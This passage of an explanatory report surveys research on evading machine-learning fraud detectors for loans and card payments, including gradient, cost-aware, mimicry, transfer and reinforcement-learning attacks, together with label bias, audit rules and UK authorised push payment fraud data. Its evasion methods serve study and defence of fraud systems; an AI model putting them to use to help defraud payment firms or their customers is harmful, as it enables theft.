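| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With standard training, the five networks flagged nearly the same share of defaults before the attack, but afterwards the share ranged from none to more than half. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this difference. An unconstrained attack would not have revealed it either, because among models with standard training, resistance to unconstrained attacks was unrelated to resistance to valid ones.

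Adversarial training worked very well for TabTransformer and RLN but barely helped VIME. TabNet flagged no defaults after this training, with or without an attack. FraudBench's good results with this defence may therefore depend on the network the researchers chose.

The benchmark also used a stronger attack, which members of the same group had described in a preprint. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it. For the rule about open accounts, the penalty is

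max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

The gradient attack then looks for changes that maximise the model's error minus the sum of the penalties. If it fails on a loan, a slower search generates many altered versions of the loan and keeps those that best fool the model, stay close to the original and break the fewest rules.

In the preprint's test on LendingClub loans, TabTransformer flagged 47.7 percent of defaults under the CAPGD gradient attack alone and 13.5 percent under the full attack sequence. Zeng and colleagues relied on CAPGD for their main results, so a stronger attack might have found more valid successes. The preprint also found that adversarial training can take little effort. The altered records used for training did not have to obey the rules, yet they raised the share of defaults TabTransformer flagged under the full attack to 70.8 percent.

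### Putting a price on each change

A tenth of a standard deviation is not an amount of money, and changing one feature by that much may be free while changing another costs thousands of dollars. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2023, gave each change a price. With c(x, x′) again as the manipulation cost and g(x) as what the attacker gains if the model accepts the record, they studied two kinds of attacker:

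- One has a fixed budget ε for each attempt, so c(x, x′) ≤ ε.
- The other wants a profit of at least τ, so g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

When τ = 0, the second condition is almost the same as the cost condition for an exploitable fault. The program searches for an attack by changing one feature at a time, each time choosing the change that moves the score furthest per dollar.

In a test on payments from the IEEE-CIS dataset, the attacker could change only three features. The researchers priced a new device type at $0.10, a new email domain at $0.20 and a different type of payment card at $20, roughly what a card cost on darknet markets. With no limit on spending, nearly every attack on a TabNet model succeeded. The average profit, the payment amount minus the cost of the changes, was about $125.

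This looks very different from the 4.3 valid successes on the same dataset in FraudBench. The two studies attacked different networks, so the comparison isn't exact. But all three of these features are categorical, and a program with a budget of 0.1 apparently could not switch a category at all. Whether a model seems safe can therefore depend on both which features the attacker can change and by how much.

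Kireev and colleagues also studied home-loan applications, where they treated 28 of 33 features as mutable. They put the cost of applying at a different hour at $0.10, a new phone number at $10, temporarily transferring a car into the applicant's name at $100 and a fake university diploma at $1,000. They also priced changes to credit scores from outside agencies, based on the trade in rented accounts. Most other lists of mutable features treat such scores as fixed.

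The simplest defence is to remove every feature an attacker can change, but this lowered accuracy from 75.5 to 68.5 percent on the payments and from 68.0 to 55.6 percent on the home loans, where guessing would achieve about 50 percent.

The other defence was adversarial training with realistic prices. Training against an attacker with a fixed budget protects small and large loans equally, although large ones are worth more to a thief. On the home loans, one model trained against a $4,000 budget sometimes let the attacker profit more than an undefended model did. Training against an attacker who wants a profit protects larger loans more. When the researchers assumed that the attacker wanted at least $1 million, this training cut the attacker's success rate by 40 percent without reducing the model's accuracy. The main limitation, according to the paper, is that a lender has to estimate the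 attacker's costs and gains.

### Labels, mutability lists and old data

In their preprint, Simonetto and colleagues assume that an altered record keeps its original label. Under that assumption, every successful attack reveals a fault that could be exploited if the change were easy enough to make. Zeng and colleagues also judge altered records by their original labels. But nobody made the altered loans, so nobody knows whether the borrowers would have repaid them. In the worked example, a borrower who asks for $300 less has a smaller debt to repay and may be slightly safer, so a slightly lower risk score may be correct.

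Kireev and colleagues drop the assumption and count any feasible change that gets the attacker accepted. This makes sense for a thief using a stolen card, who commits fraud whichever device they use. For loans, this approach treats a real pay rise and a false income claim as the same change, although only the false claim leaves the applicant's risk unchanged.

Researchers also use their own judgement to decide which features are mutable. Zeng and colleagues let a borrower change the amount, income, purpose and term of a loan. But income is much harder to fake if the lender checks payslips, and a borrower who rents an account can change bureau data that the list marks as fixed. Firms also calculate some features from others. If a payer switches to a new device, the fields the payment firm calculates from the device may change too, but the mask keeps them fixed.

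The data are public and fairly old, with the LendingClub file dating from 2018 and the IEEE-CIS competition from 2019, and Sparkov contains no real payments. The researchers also split the records at random instead of by date, so the tests don't show how well a model handles fraud methods that appeared after its training data ended. They altered each record separately, whereas a real fraudster can learn from a series of accepted and refused payments.

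The LendingClub labels are also selective, so the test leaves out refused applicants, who have the most reason to alter an application.

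## Simulated attackers against card fraud detection

A card thief can learn from each accepted or refused payment, but the tests in the previous section did not account for this. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker that learns this way. In one test, a neural network accepted 97 percent of the attacker's payments, while a different kind of model trained on the same data accepted 28 percent.

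### How a firm scores a card payment

A card payment typically goes through four steps:

1. The firm receives the raw fields, such as the amount, the time, the card brand and the merchant's country.
2. Software looks up earlier payments and calculates totals and averages, such as the number of payments on the card in the past 24 hours. It can do the same for the *terminal*, meaning the shop's card reader or online checkout.
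3. Hand-written rules and a classifier assess the raw fields and the totals together.
4. The firm approves the payment, blocks it or sends it to an analyst for review.

The software also compares the new payment with earlier ones. If payments on a card average €40 with a standard deviation of €15, a payment of €100 is (100 − 40)/15 = 4 standard deviations above the average. Calculated features like this can far outnumber the raw fields. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023), a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, draws on a production system for which experts had designed about 250 of them.

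### Why payment labels are late and incomplete

A blocked payment may never get a true label, and a missed fraud gets one only after someone reports it. Analysts could fill some of these gaps, but they check only a few payments, mostly the ones that look most suspicious.

Firms commonly count every blocked case as fraud when they train the next model. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) tested this practice on more than 500,000 online applications to open a bank account, about 1 percent of them fraudulent. Refused applications leave the same gap in the labels as blocked payments. The researchers trained a first model on three months of data, then moved forward one month at a time. In each later round, they labelled as fraud every application that an earlier model had flagged.

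They set the threshold in each round so that the model appeared to flag 5 percent of genuine applicants. The rate measured against the true labels was much higher, and it roughly tripled from the first round to the last. For older applicants, the paper gives 30 percent against 8 percent. Its figures for younger applicants are 15 and 15 percent, which is probably a misprint. When a model wrongly flags a genuine applicant, that person is labeled a fraud in the next training set. The next model then learns to flag similar people, and the firm's own test counts this as a success.

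Late reports cause the opposite error. Suppose a firm tests its model on 100,000 recent payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Customers have not yet reported 300 of the frauds, so the firm's records list those as genuine. The model flags 1 percent of the 99,000 genuine payments, or 990, and 70 percent of the frauds, including 210 of the unreported ones. The records therefore show 1,200 false alarms among 99,300 "genuine" payments, a rate of 1.21 percent. If the firm allows a false-alarm rate of only 1 percent, it will raise the threshold for flagging payments and let more fraud through.

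Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, found that unreported fraud can inflate the measured rate of false alarms by as much as 190 percent. If a firm tries to correct this by relabeling just enough high-scoring payments as fraud to match the known fraud rate, it will underestimate its false alarms, because the mistakes fall on genuine payments with high scores, which are the false alarms the test should count. Tittelfitz proves that no comparable method with the same number of mistakes underestimates them more. A better method is to train several weaker models on separate slices of the data and use their votes to decide which labels to change.

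### Requiring fresh audits before automating a decision

A firm can also check some payments at random, including those the model considers safe. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes that software should approve or block payments by itself only while recent random audits support this. For each range of scores, the firm counts the audited payments whose outcomes it now knows (n) and the errors among them (k). It may automate the decision if

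U(k, n) + L × a ≤ α

Here U is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate, a is the average age of the audits, α is the highest error rate the firm will tolerate, and L is the fastest rise in the error rate the firm allows for. As the audits get older, L × a grows, and the firm needs better results to keep the decision automatic.

Deng simulated the audits on public data. On one day in the IEEE-CIS payment data, the firm had outcomes for 6,643 audited payments with low scores, of which 85 (1.28 percent) were fraudulent. The upper estimate of the fraud rate was 1.906 percent, just under the limit of 2 percent, so the software could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. Analysts decided on the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, which meant they reviewed 24.4 percent of all payments. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48 percent) were fraudulent.

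This calculation set L to zero. The audits were 15.2 days old on average, so allowing for a rise of just over 0.006 percentage points a day would have used up the remaining margin. The table shows how quickly automation disappears as the allowance grows. The CCFD column uses the anonymised European card payments from the previous section, and the BAF column uses synthetic bank account applications.

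| Allowed rise per period, as a share of the limit | IEEE-CIS (period: one day) | CCFD (one hour) | BAF (one month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% automated | 67.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 99.3% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 99.2% |

Some assumption about L is unavoidable. Deng proves that past outcomes alone cannot guarantee anything about today's payments, because the labels that have not arrived yet could all be good or all be bad. This limitation is serious when someone is looking for an exploitable fault, because a fraudster who finds a profile that the model scores as safe can raise the fraud rate there overnight, probably much faster than the firm allowed for. Random audits would still catch some of these payments. A firm that audits 10 percent would check about 20 of a fraudster's 200 payments, but it would learn their outcomes only after a delay, which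 was three days in the main IEEE-CIS test.

Audits also take up the time that automation is supposed to save. In the IEEE-CIS data, analysts had to review 27.0 percent of payments when the firm audited 5 percent, 23.2 percent when it audited 10 percent, and 37.6 percent when it audited 30 percent. The software could approve fewer payments when the firm audited too few, and audits became the main burden when it audited too many.

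On both card datasets, the audits never provided enough evidence to let the software block payments automatically. The method also failed a test that Deng set in advance on the BAF data. An allowance of 10 percent should have sent every application back to analysts, but the software still decided 99.2 percent of them. A firm therefore cannot copy a standard value of L from another dataset.

### Copying a bank customer's habits

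Some earlier attacks exploited the way fraud detectors use a customer's past spending. They targeted BankSealer, which profiles each online banking user and ranks suspicious transactions. Carminati, Caron and colleagues (2015) reported that it detected up to 98 percent of frauds, and a leading Italian bank used a version of it.

In a *mimicry* attack, the fraudster makes payments that look like the victim's own. In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) built a tool that did this and tested it on data from one of Italy's largest banks. They confirmed that such attacks were feasible and measured the cost and effort involved. The attack is much harder than stealing a card because, according to Lunghi and colleagues, it assumes that the fraudster has put malware on the victim's device and can see past payments.

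A fraudster can also train a substitute for the bank's model and test attacks on it. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* because attacks that evade one model often evade related ones. The survey *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) explains that the simulated attacker could freely choose only the time and amount of each payment, and could not directly edit the features the bank calculated. On data from two real banks, the simulated attacks evaded detection 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the detector. Giving the attacker more information made little difference unless it included everything about the system. Keeping some details secret may therefore protect a bank less than choosing a better detector.

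An attacker with a high evasion rate may still steal little money, since the payments that pass may be small. *FRAUDability* (2023), which estimates how vulnerable individual bank customers are to fraud, also recorded the money taken in simulated attacks. It ranged from about €2,500 to €4,300 in tests that varied how much the attacker knew.

An unreported fraud can also make the next one easier, because the bank treats it as a genuine payment when training its next model. *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, studies deliberate attacks on a bank's training data, known as *poisoning*, and possible defences against them.

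### How FRAUD-RLA learns from refusals

The attacker in FRAUD-RLA has stolen or cloned cards but no malware and no record of past payments. The study divides the features of a payment x into three groups:

x = (x_c, x_k, x_u)

The attacker controls some of a payment's features (x_c), including the amount, and knows but cannot change others (x_k), such as the card's brand. The attacker does not know the remaining features (x_u), which usually include totals from the past payments of the card and the terminal. The attacker may know in general how the detector works, but not the weights of the trained model.

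The study uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward. In each round, the program receives the known features of a card, chooses values for the features it controls and submits the payment. Its reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if not. The program then becomes more likely to submit payments like the accepted ones. It also learns which combinations of values look normal, since a large amount may look normal in a luxury shop but not elsewhere.

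Attackers of image classifiers often test many versions of an image before using one. A card thief can't test without risk, because each test is an attempted fraud that may get the card blocked. A simulated attacker therefore has to balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating those that already work. It doesn't need to make payments look normal to a human, because investigators see only the few that the system flags.

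Lunghi and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of data:

- simulated card payments from a generator, with totals for each customer and terminal
- the real CCFD payments, for which the researchers chose at random which anonymised features the attacker could control
- artificial clusters of points that do not represent payments at all

Every dataset was balanced so that half of the cases were frauds. One detector was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and the other was a neural network. Both also had a rule that refused any payment with a feature value among the most extreme 10 percent in the training data.

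The comparison attack was a simple form of mimicry that drew its values from the pattern of genuine payments. It had the advantage of access to at least 1,000 genuine payments beforehand, while FRAUD-RLA started with none. The table gives the share of fraudulent payments that the detector accepted. In the CCFD rows marked 75 percent, the attacker knew but could not change a quarter of the features, and did not know another half.

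| Data | Features beyond the attacker's control | Detector | FRAUD-RLA, first 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | None | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Generator | None | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Generator | Customer and terminal totals | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Generator | Customer and terminal totals | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
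| CCFD | None | Random forest | 87% | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| CCFD | None | Neural network | 87% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| CCFD | 75% | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| CCFD | 75% | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

FRAUD-RLA's results against the comparison attack, mimicry, are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that it consistently did better. In the paper's tests, mimicry did better whenever the attacker controlled every feature. On one set of artificial points, the random forest accepted all of the mimicry attack's cases and only about half of FRAUD-RLA's. FRAUD-RLA did better when many features were unknown or fixed, which is also the more realistic situation.

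On the generator data, the two detectors would have looked about equally good in an ordinary accuracy test. The random forest caught 82 percent of ordinary frauds and the neural network caught 81 percent. But when the attacker could not see or change the totals, the random forest accepted only 28 percent of FRAUD-RLA's payments, not far above the 18 percent of ordinary frauds it missed, while the neural network accepted 97 percent. The neural network had the same totals as inputs, so a model needs to give enough weight to features that an attacker can't control, not just have them as inputs.

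For a rough estimate of a thief's costs, suppose each of the 4,000 payments uses a new stolen card. At $20 per card, the price Kireev and colleagues assumed in the test described earlier, the cards cost $80,000. Against the random forest, 1,120 payments go through, so each successful payment costs about $71 in cards. Against the neural network, 3,880 go through, at about $21 each. Whether either attack makes money depends on the size of the payments, which the study leaves out. FRAUD-RLA earns the same reward for a €5 payment as for a €500 one, so it may have learned to make payments that are too small to be profitable.

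### Attacks that transfer between card models

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested whether frauds altered to evade one model would also evade another. They trained a logistic regression on the CCFD payments and used its gradient to shift each feature of the frauds it had caught. The share of frauds it detected fell from 92 to 56 percent. They then ran the 36 altered frauds that had evaded it through a random forest trained on the same data. The forest had detected about 95 percent of frauds before the attack, but it missed 34 of these 36.

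These results suggest that running two models side by side may add little protection if both learned from the same data. But the attack was unrealistic. The bank that supplied the data had replaced most of the original fields with weighted combinations of them to protect confidentiality. The researchers shifted every combination by 2.2 units, and nobody knows whether any real payment could produce the result. The amount also changed by only 2.2, from €19.73 to €17.53 in the paper's example, so the features a thief could most obviously control had little to do with the attack's success.

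The study also did not test random shifts of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the 94 percent reflects a weakness that the two models share. The forest may simply miss frauds that are shifted a long way in any direction.

### Training on the payment and its totals together

A fraudster who changes one payment also changes the totals calculated from it. Suppose the payments on a card add up to €1,200 for the past hour, including the current payment of €100. If the fraudster lowers this payment to €50, the total becomes €1,150. A test that changes only one of these numbers creates a payment that could not exist. A test that changes the totals freely has the same problem, because to raise the number of payments in the past day from 5 to 12, someone would have to make seven more payments or change when the others took place.

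Melo and colleagues call their solution *attack propagation*. It is a form of the adversarial training described in the previous section, with an added step that updates the totals. Starting from a model trained on ordinary payments, the builder repeats these steps until the model stops improving against new attacks:

1. A program takes a sample of known frauds and searches for changes to their raw fields that lower the fraud score, within a fixed budget.
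2. The program updates the totals to match. It can recalculate a sum exactly. If the time of the payment changes, a different set of earlier payments may fall within the past day, so the program estimates the new totals to save time.
3. The builder adds the altered frauds to the training data and updates the model.

The budget weights each change by how difficult it would be for a fraudster. If all the changes together use 100 points, a false network address uses 3 and a false location 4. Changing the time uses up to 18, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a completely different card 49. The researchers based these values on interviews with fraud experts but describe them as illustrative.

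The researchers tested the method on about 34 million real online card payments, of which 1.2 percent were fraudulent. The training data covered 10 weeks, and the final test used the last 6 weeks. With no attack, the original model caught 58 percent of frauds when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of genuine payments. The researchers measured performance as the average share of frauds caught at false-alarm rates up to 1 percent. Moderate attacks would have cut the original model's performance by about 30 percent, and the most aggressive ones would have made it no better than guessing. Training with attack propagation prevented these losses.

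The protected models performed 4 to 7 percent worse on ordinary payments. If such a model did equally well on altered and unaltered frauds, it would catch more fraud overall only once roughly 13 to 23 percent of frauds came from attackers who adapted in this way (4/30 and 7/30).

The simulated attacker had access to unusually detailed information, because it received the model's exact score and not just its decision to accept or reject a payment. The test was also easier than real fraud because the program altered one payment at a time, whereas a real thief's first payment counts toward the totals for every later payment on the same card.

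### When normal spending is costly to imitate

It is hard to say whether a thief can change a feature based on the cardholder's past behaviour, because the thief can't alter last month's payments but can choose a new payment that resembles them. A payment is genuine if the cardholder wanted to make it, and resembling earlier payments is only a proxy for that.

A thief who imitates the card owner's usual payments can take only limited amounts. In the earlier example, payments on a card averaged €40 with a standard deviation of €15. If the firm accepts payments up to two standard deviations above the average, and no more than four a day, the thief can take €70 at a time, or €280 a day. The stolen payments also raise the limit on each later payment. If the card had 20 earlier payments, four payments of €70 raise the average to €45 and the standard deviation to about €17.70, so the next payment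 can be about €80. The thief can gradually take more this way, but continuing the theft gives the owner more time to notice it.

Earlier research cited by Lunghi and colleagues suggests that most fraudsters do not imitate the cardholder before their first fraud with a new card. They may have little reason to if they can easily get another card. In the Feedzai tests, switching cards was one of the most effective changes because it reset the count of recent payments. Imitation is easy if the cardholder normally spends a lot, or if malware shows the fraudster what the cardholder usually buys.

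Totals for a terminal are harder to imitate because they include other people's payments. On the generator data, the best mimicry attack succeeded against the random forest 86 percent of the time when the attacker controlled all features, 57 percent when the attacker could not control the terminal totals, and 26 percent when the attacker could control neither the terminal totals nor the customer totals.

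Pombal and colleagues added two artificial features that made fraud easier to detect in one group, then made those features useless in the test period, as if fraudsters had adapted. The models had relied on the added features so heavily that they failed to learn some useful patterns in the other features, and they performed worse than models that had never had the additions. A proxy can therefore still harm a firm's model after fraudsters learn to fake it.

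Lunghi and colleagues say they are studying a defence that trains a model to favour features attackers cannot see or control, but they have not yet reported results. This defence resembles the stable blanket described earlier. It would not help when fraudsters trick genuine customers into making payments themselves.

### From simulations to live payment systems

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, compared a laboratory attack with one on a live fraud detection system. On a public dataset of German loans, their altered applications fooled the model every time. They then used a stand-in model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted them to the live system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals, but accepted only 6 of the 44 (13.6 percent) without a human check.

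With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6 to 27 percent. The gap between 100 and 13.6 percent shows that success against a public dataset can be a poor guide to success against a working system. It does not measure how much safer live systems are in general, because the researchers did not identify the live system or say what kind of transactions it handled.

The data used in FRAUD-RLA also differ greatly from normal conditions. The CCFD payments cover two days in September 2013, and the controllable features were chosen at random, so they may include some that no thief could change. Balancing the datasets made the detection task unusual. In CCFD, the two detectors caught about 90 percent of ordinary frauds, while Feedzai's model caught 58 percent at a false-alarm rate low enough for everyday use. So a live system may miss many ordinary frauds even if it resists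 clever ones.

Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA is not an immediate threat to any real system. It does not handle features with fixed categories, limits on how often someone can pay, or delays while an analyst reviews a payment. The researchers also weakened the attack by using the same settings on every dataset and giving the program no genuine payments to learn from. A determined criminal group could adapt the method to a particular firm.

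Comparing the detectors is probably more useful than looking at any single success rate, though the random forest's advantage also varied. It accepted 28 percent of FRAUD-RLA's payments on the generator data when the totals were out of the attacker's reach, but 64 percent on CCFD when three quarters of the features were. A payment firm could get better evidence by submitting altered test payments to its own system, as Cartella and colleagues did, and recording both the number and value of those that pass.

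## Bank transfers that the genuine customer is tricked into making

The simulated thieves in the previous section had to make each payment look like the cardholder's own. A fraudster can avoid this by tricking the customer into making the payment. Banks and regulators in the United Kingdom call this *authorised push payment fraud*, or APP fraud. Because the customer logs in as usual, on their own phone and at home, the bank correctly identifies who is paying but doesn't detect that the money is going to an account the fraudster controls.

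### The fraud and its cost since 2020

The yearly figures from UK Finance, the banking trade body, cover two kinds of APP fraud (*Annual Fraud Report 2026*, 2026). In "malicious redirection", the customer means to pay someone real, but the money goes to someone else. For example, a house buyer may get a message, apparently from their solicitor, with new account details. In "malicious payee" fraud, the money reaches the account the customer meant to pay, but the goods, investment or relationship is fake.

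The table gives losses before any refund. The half-year figures come from UK Finance's half-year reports, as covered in The Independent's *Investment scams pushing up amount of money being lost to APP fraud* (2025) and LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026).

| Period | Losses | Cases | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £420.7m | 154,614 | 42% |
| 2021 | £583.2m | 195,996 | 44% |
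| 2022 | £485.2m | 207,372 | 59% |
| 2023 | £459.7m | 232,427 | 62% |
| 2024 | £484.0m | 231,474 | 56% |
| 2025 | £576.4m | 248,070 | 61% |
| First half of 2025 | £257.5m | 110,747 | 62% |
| First half of 2026 | £316m | 138,345 | 65% |

Malicious redirection's share of losses fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses from malicious payee fraud rose by 35 percent in 2025, to £437 million, and about half of that came from fake investments.

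Losses from unauthorised fraud, in which a third party makes the payment, fell from £783.8 million in 2020 to £703.4 million in 2025. The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026) reports UK Finance's argument that better authentication and fraud detection are pushing criminals towards scams in which victims make the payment themselves. The totals are consistent with this but do not prove it, since online shopping and social media also gave scammers more ways to reach people.

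### Why a familiar device is the wrong evidence

Checking the device, location and login helps a bank catch account theft because a thief usually gets at least one of them wrong. But these features show who is paying, and a bank that treats them as signs of a legitimate payment is using them as proxies for legitimacy.

In this invented example, 10,000 transfers of £5,000 each go from customers' accounts to people they have never paid before. Thieves make 100 of these transfers from stolen accounts, and scammers trick customers into making another 100. The device and login look familiar in 90 percent of legitimate transfers, 5 percent of thefts and 90 percent of scams.

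| Device and login | Genuine | Thefts | Scams | Fraud rate if the bank labels scams as genuine | True fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8,820 | 5 | 90 | 0.06% | 1.07% |
| Unfamiliar | 980 | 95 | 10 | 8.8% | 9.7% |

If the bank's data label the scams as genuine payments, the model will underestimate the risk of familiar-looking transfers by a factor of 19. Correct labels would fix that estimate, but the model still could not tell which of the familiar-looking transfers were scams. Scams make up about 1 percent of both rows, so the device and login carry almost no information about them, and the bank needs different features as well as correct labels.

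The fraudster in this example puts effort into deceiving the customer and never alters the features that the bank relies on. A customer who believes the story supplies the right device, location and password all at once. Lists of mutable features, like those used to test fraud models, would probably mark the customer's own device as something an attacker cannot change.

The same limit applies to payments that customers approve in their bank's app. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) covers transfers that customers start through another company's app or website. Fraud is lower when customers approve these transfers in their bank's app than in a browser, but it is growing faster in the app. APP fraud makes up more than two thirds of all reported fraud cases on these transfers.

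### What the older records lacked

In 2020, the first year for which UK Finance has comparable figures for authorised fraud, victims still bore more than half of the losses. A bank that owed the customer nothing had little reason to investigate whether a transfer was a scam, a bad purchase or a change of mind. Many scam transfers probably stayed in the training data as genuine payments because the customer had authorised them. This is an inference from the banks' incentives, and the industry totals don't show how each bank recorded such complaints.

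Scams can also go unreported for much longer than stolen cards. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, cites evidence that victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. That figure comes from 594 cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents victims, so it may not be typical.

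Many scams consist of a series of payments, and the early ones can look ordinary. The averages below are calculated from UK Finance's totals for 2025.

| Type of scam | Payments per case | Average payment | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 1.5 | £450 | £670 |
| Investment | 3.8 | £3,870 | £14,870 |
| Romance | 9.7 | £640 | £6,190 |
| All APP fraud | 2.1 | £1,110 | £2,320 |

According to UK Finance, investment scams often start with small payments, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. Each payment the customer doesn't question makes the fraudster look more like an established payee. Until the customer reports the scam, those payments also count as genuine in the bank's training data, as unreported card frauds do.

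### The reimbursement rule of October 2024

Until 2024, refunds depended largely on a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed it returned 68 percent of what their customers lost, while other firms returned 17 percent (48 percent including TSB, a bank with its own refund guarantee).

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and payment firms have had to refund eligible victims, usually within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each bear half of the cost. The main terms are as follows:

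- The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that send money between UK accounts over Faster Payments, the country's near-instant transfer system, or CHAPS, its system for high-value transfers.
- Firms must refund up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator had first proposed £415,000 but lowered the limit after industry objections, according to The Paypers' *UK banks pay GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims* (2026).
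- The sending firm may deduct up to £100.
- Victims must claim within 13 months of the payment.
- A firm can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example in ignoring warnings. It can't use this exception or the £100 deduction against someone whose vulnerability made it harder to resist the scam.
- The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, and ordinary disputes over goods or services.

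The rule changes which payments are worth stopping, even if the bank's model stays the same. Suppose that stopping a genuine payment costs the bank k in staff time and annoyed customers, and that the bank bears a share s of any scam of A pounds. If p is the chance that the payment is a scam, stopping it makes financial sense when

p > k / (k + sA).

If k is £10 and the payment is £5,000, a bank that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to stop the payment. A bank that bears half the loss should stop it if the chance of a scam is above about 0.4 percent. Receiving banks had generally not contributed to refunds before, so they moved roughly from bearing none of the loss to bearing half.

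### Whether the rule reduced fraud

In the rule's first year, to September 2025, firms returned £173 million, or 88 percent of the money lost in eligible claims, according to the regulator's figures reported in The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives the same rate for the first 18 months and says that firms rejected only 3 percent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. The 88 percent rate excludes claims that firms judged to be outside the rule. Frontier Economics found that refunds rose from 54 to 65 percent of losses across all the domestic consumer scams in its data.

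Frontier also found that losses from Faster Payments were about 21 percent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The losses reported by UK Finance rose by 19 percent in 2025, partly because it counts a scam when a firm closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the payment occurs. A claim closed in 2025 may concern an investment scam from 2023. To compare periods fairly, Frontier counted only losses victims reported within six months. This leaves out many investment scams, so its result is weak evidence about the type of fraud that costs most.

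The rate fell by between 52 and 94 percent at the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size, and by no more than 23 percent at the five that had received the least. This fits the idea that firms with the most to lose acted first, and several of them told Frontier that the rule had prompted their spending. But firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next, so some of the difference might have appeared without the rule.

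The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. It concludes that the rule caused the fall "at least partially". In its own announcement, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator attributes the whole fall to the rule, which is more than the evidence supports.

Some fraud probably moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Which? (2026), a consumer group, also points to a sharp rise in transfers within the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover either. Frontier first estimated a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. It then added a likely fall in scams not yet reported and counted the whole rise in international fraud as a cost of the rule. On those assumptions, the result ranges from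 a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million.

The figures for 2026 raise further doubt about whether the fall has lasted. Losses from purchase scams rose by 24 percent in the first half of the year. Late reporting is a weak explanation for this rise, because buyers soon notice when goods do not arrive. Frontier's data, which end in September 2025, had already shown more low-value scams that spring and summer. However, firms closed 6 percent fewer eligible claims in the first quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025, so part of the growth may be in losses that the rule does not cover.

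### Whether the rule improved the labels

The rule requires the sending firm to investigate each claim and record whether it qualifies. When that firm asks the receiving firm for its half of the refund, the receiving firm learns which of its accounts took the money. Both firms should now have labels that they often lacked before. In the first 18 months, customers made about 438,300 claims, and firms judged about 301,500 of them eligible.

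There is less evidence that victims became more likely to report scams. Frontier cites a January 2025 survey in which only 24 percent of consumers knew of the rule and about half of victims sought a refund. It found no sign that the share who claim had changed. If that share has not changed, about half of scams may still leave no label.

The new labels also have faults of their own:

- They record eligibility for a refund, which is not the same as fraud. A scam payment to a cryptocurrency exchange is outside the rule, so a bank that trains only on eligible claims would label it as genuine.
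- The 13-month deadline may exclude many investment scams, if Refundee's average of 18 months is anywhere near right.
- Some firms refund small claims without pursuing the receiving firm for its share, and Frontier found that one firm had left such refunds out of its reports. The receiving firm may then never learn about the account.
- A customer who falsely claims to be a victim and gets a refund becomes an example of fraud. Firms rejected 0.5 percent of claims by value for this reason, although a few suspect more.

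The rule clearly strengthened incentives and gave firms a procedure that should produce more labels. The idea that models trained on those labels catch more scams is still conjecture, because Frontier's estimates combine the effects of everything firms did.

Better labels and incentives alone could also lead to too many checks. In the invented example, correct labels raise the estimated risk of familiar-looking transfers to 1.07 percent, above the 0.4 percent at which the bank should act. The bank would then interrupt all 8,915 of them, although 8,820 are genuine.

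### Checking the payee's name

*Confirmation of Payee* compares the name that the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. The largest UK banking groups introduced it from 2020, covering about 90 percent of Faster Payments and CHAPS transactions, and more firms joined in 2023 and 2024. The check works best against malicious redirection, because the names don't match if the customer enters their solicitor's name but the account belongs to someone else.

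Losses from redirection have fallen since 2020, but too many other things changed to tell how much of the fall is due to the check. The check does little against a malicious payee, because the customer already has the right name for the account. UK Finance points out that someone who believes an investment firm is real is likely to pay despite any warnings they see.

### The receiving account's history

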